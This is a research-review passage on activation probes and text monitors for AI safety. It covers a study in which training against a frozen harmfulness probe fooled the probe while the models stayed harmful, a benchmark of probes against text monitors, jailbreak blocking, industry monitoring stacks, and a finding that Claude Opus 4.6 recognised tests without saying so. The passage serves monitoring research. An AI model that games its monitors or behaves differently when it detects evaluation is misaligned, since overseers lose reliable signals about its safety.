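After ProCon, a steady projection is no longer good evidence that the model is safe, because the training kept it steady. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how badly a signal can fail once a model has trained on it.

Training started from two models that readily comply with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B model with its refusal direction removed and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for harmfulness, and the training update pushed those scores towards the harmless side. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary text.

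When the researchers kept the probe frozen, its loss term fell to zero, so it was classifying the answers as clearly harmless. But the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 out of 1 for both models. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary while the models kept answering harmful requests. A developer monitoring only that probe would have thought the problem was solved.

When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, the answers did become less harmful. The same approach raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several.

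The honesty result looks solid, since the answers stayed coherent and relevant. The harmlessness result is weaker because, at the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals, and many were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama model said a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

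The researchers then fitted new probes to see whether training had hidden the information. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The paper presents these results as evidence against a view it attributes to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

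That conclusion is reasonable for probes that judge individual answers, but less so for monitoring checkpoints. The new probes were tested on labelled examples from the same source as their training data. A high AUC on these examples shows that the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless text, and even an untrained network can separate the two to some extent. The purpose of monitoring checkpoints is to find out whether the model has become more likely to write the harmful text, and the frozen probe was wrong about that.

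ProCon uses a frozen direction too, but Du and colleagues' models did stay safer. The most likely reason is that ProCon is meant to keep a safe model close to where it started, whereas the probe was used to make an unsafe model safe. There are probably more ways to satisfy a single probe without becoming safe than to lose safety while thousands of projections stay fixed. A developer who uses a penalty like this should still monitor the run with a signal the penalty doesn't include, such as Haseeb and Tahir's ΔS.

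### Probes compared with text monitors

Once a model is in use, a developer can check its answers by probing its activations or by having another model read the text. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared the two on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They tested four probes and two text monitors: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they fine-tuned for the job, and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier with 4 billion parameters.

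These are the results for both text monitors and for two of the probes, one that averages over the whole answer and one that uses a rolling average. The first column of numbers is for complete answers, and the rest are for answers checked as the model writes them:

| Monitor | AUC | Harmful answers caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
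| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The text monitors were slightly more accurate on complete answers. Qwen3Guard also raised its alarms earliest, but it flagged more than three times as many safe answers as the rolling probe did, and a stricter threshold would have delayed some of its alarms. At 3% of the way through an answer, it was probably judging mostly the request. Guan and colleagues point out that an early alarm doesn't necessarily come before the harmful content.

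The probes' thresholds were less dependable. When Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on complete answers, the actual rate on the test data was 19.0% for the whole-answer probe, 12.2% for the rolling probe, and 5.6% for Qwen3Guard.

The probes' big advantage is that they need little extra computation. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much as the rolling probe, which reuses activations that the model computes anyway while writing its answer. That ratio doesn't apply to screening checkpoints during fine-tuning, because the developer has to run the measurement prompts through the model just to get the activations.

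Guan and colleagues also used the rolling probe to protect a model that had already lost some safety. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of safer and less safe answers, which lowered the average success rate of two jailbreaks to 5.8%. Fine-tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca then raised the rate to 50.0%. Substituting a refusal for every answer the probe flagged cut the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

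Blocking flagged answers works without any early warning, because the probe checks each answer after the model has written it. The probe read the activations of a separate 32-billion-parameter model as that model processed the finished conversation. Fine-tuning the smaller model therefore couldn't disturb the probe, whereas it could disturb a monitor inside the fine-tuned model. But running every conversation through a larger model gives up the compute savings that make probes attractive. Text monitors also lowered the jailbreaks' success rate when Guan and colleagues used them to trigger the blocking, and none of the jailbreaks was designed to evade the monitor.

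### Current practice at AI companies

The largest AI companies already use probes as a first check that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes are the bottom layer, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed systems in which probes pass suspicious cases to a language model. Those systems screen for misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or hacking, not for misalignment in the model itself.

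Anthropic is also moving its interpretability research towards monitoring. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may start to miss things. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

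*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training improves both until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some situations as tests without mentioning it in its answers. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, and collecting more answers to the same test wouldn't reveal the difference.
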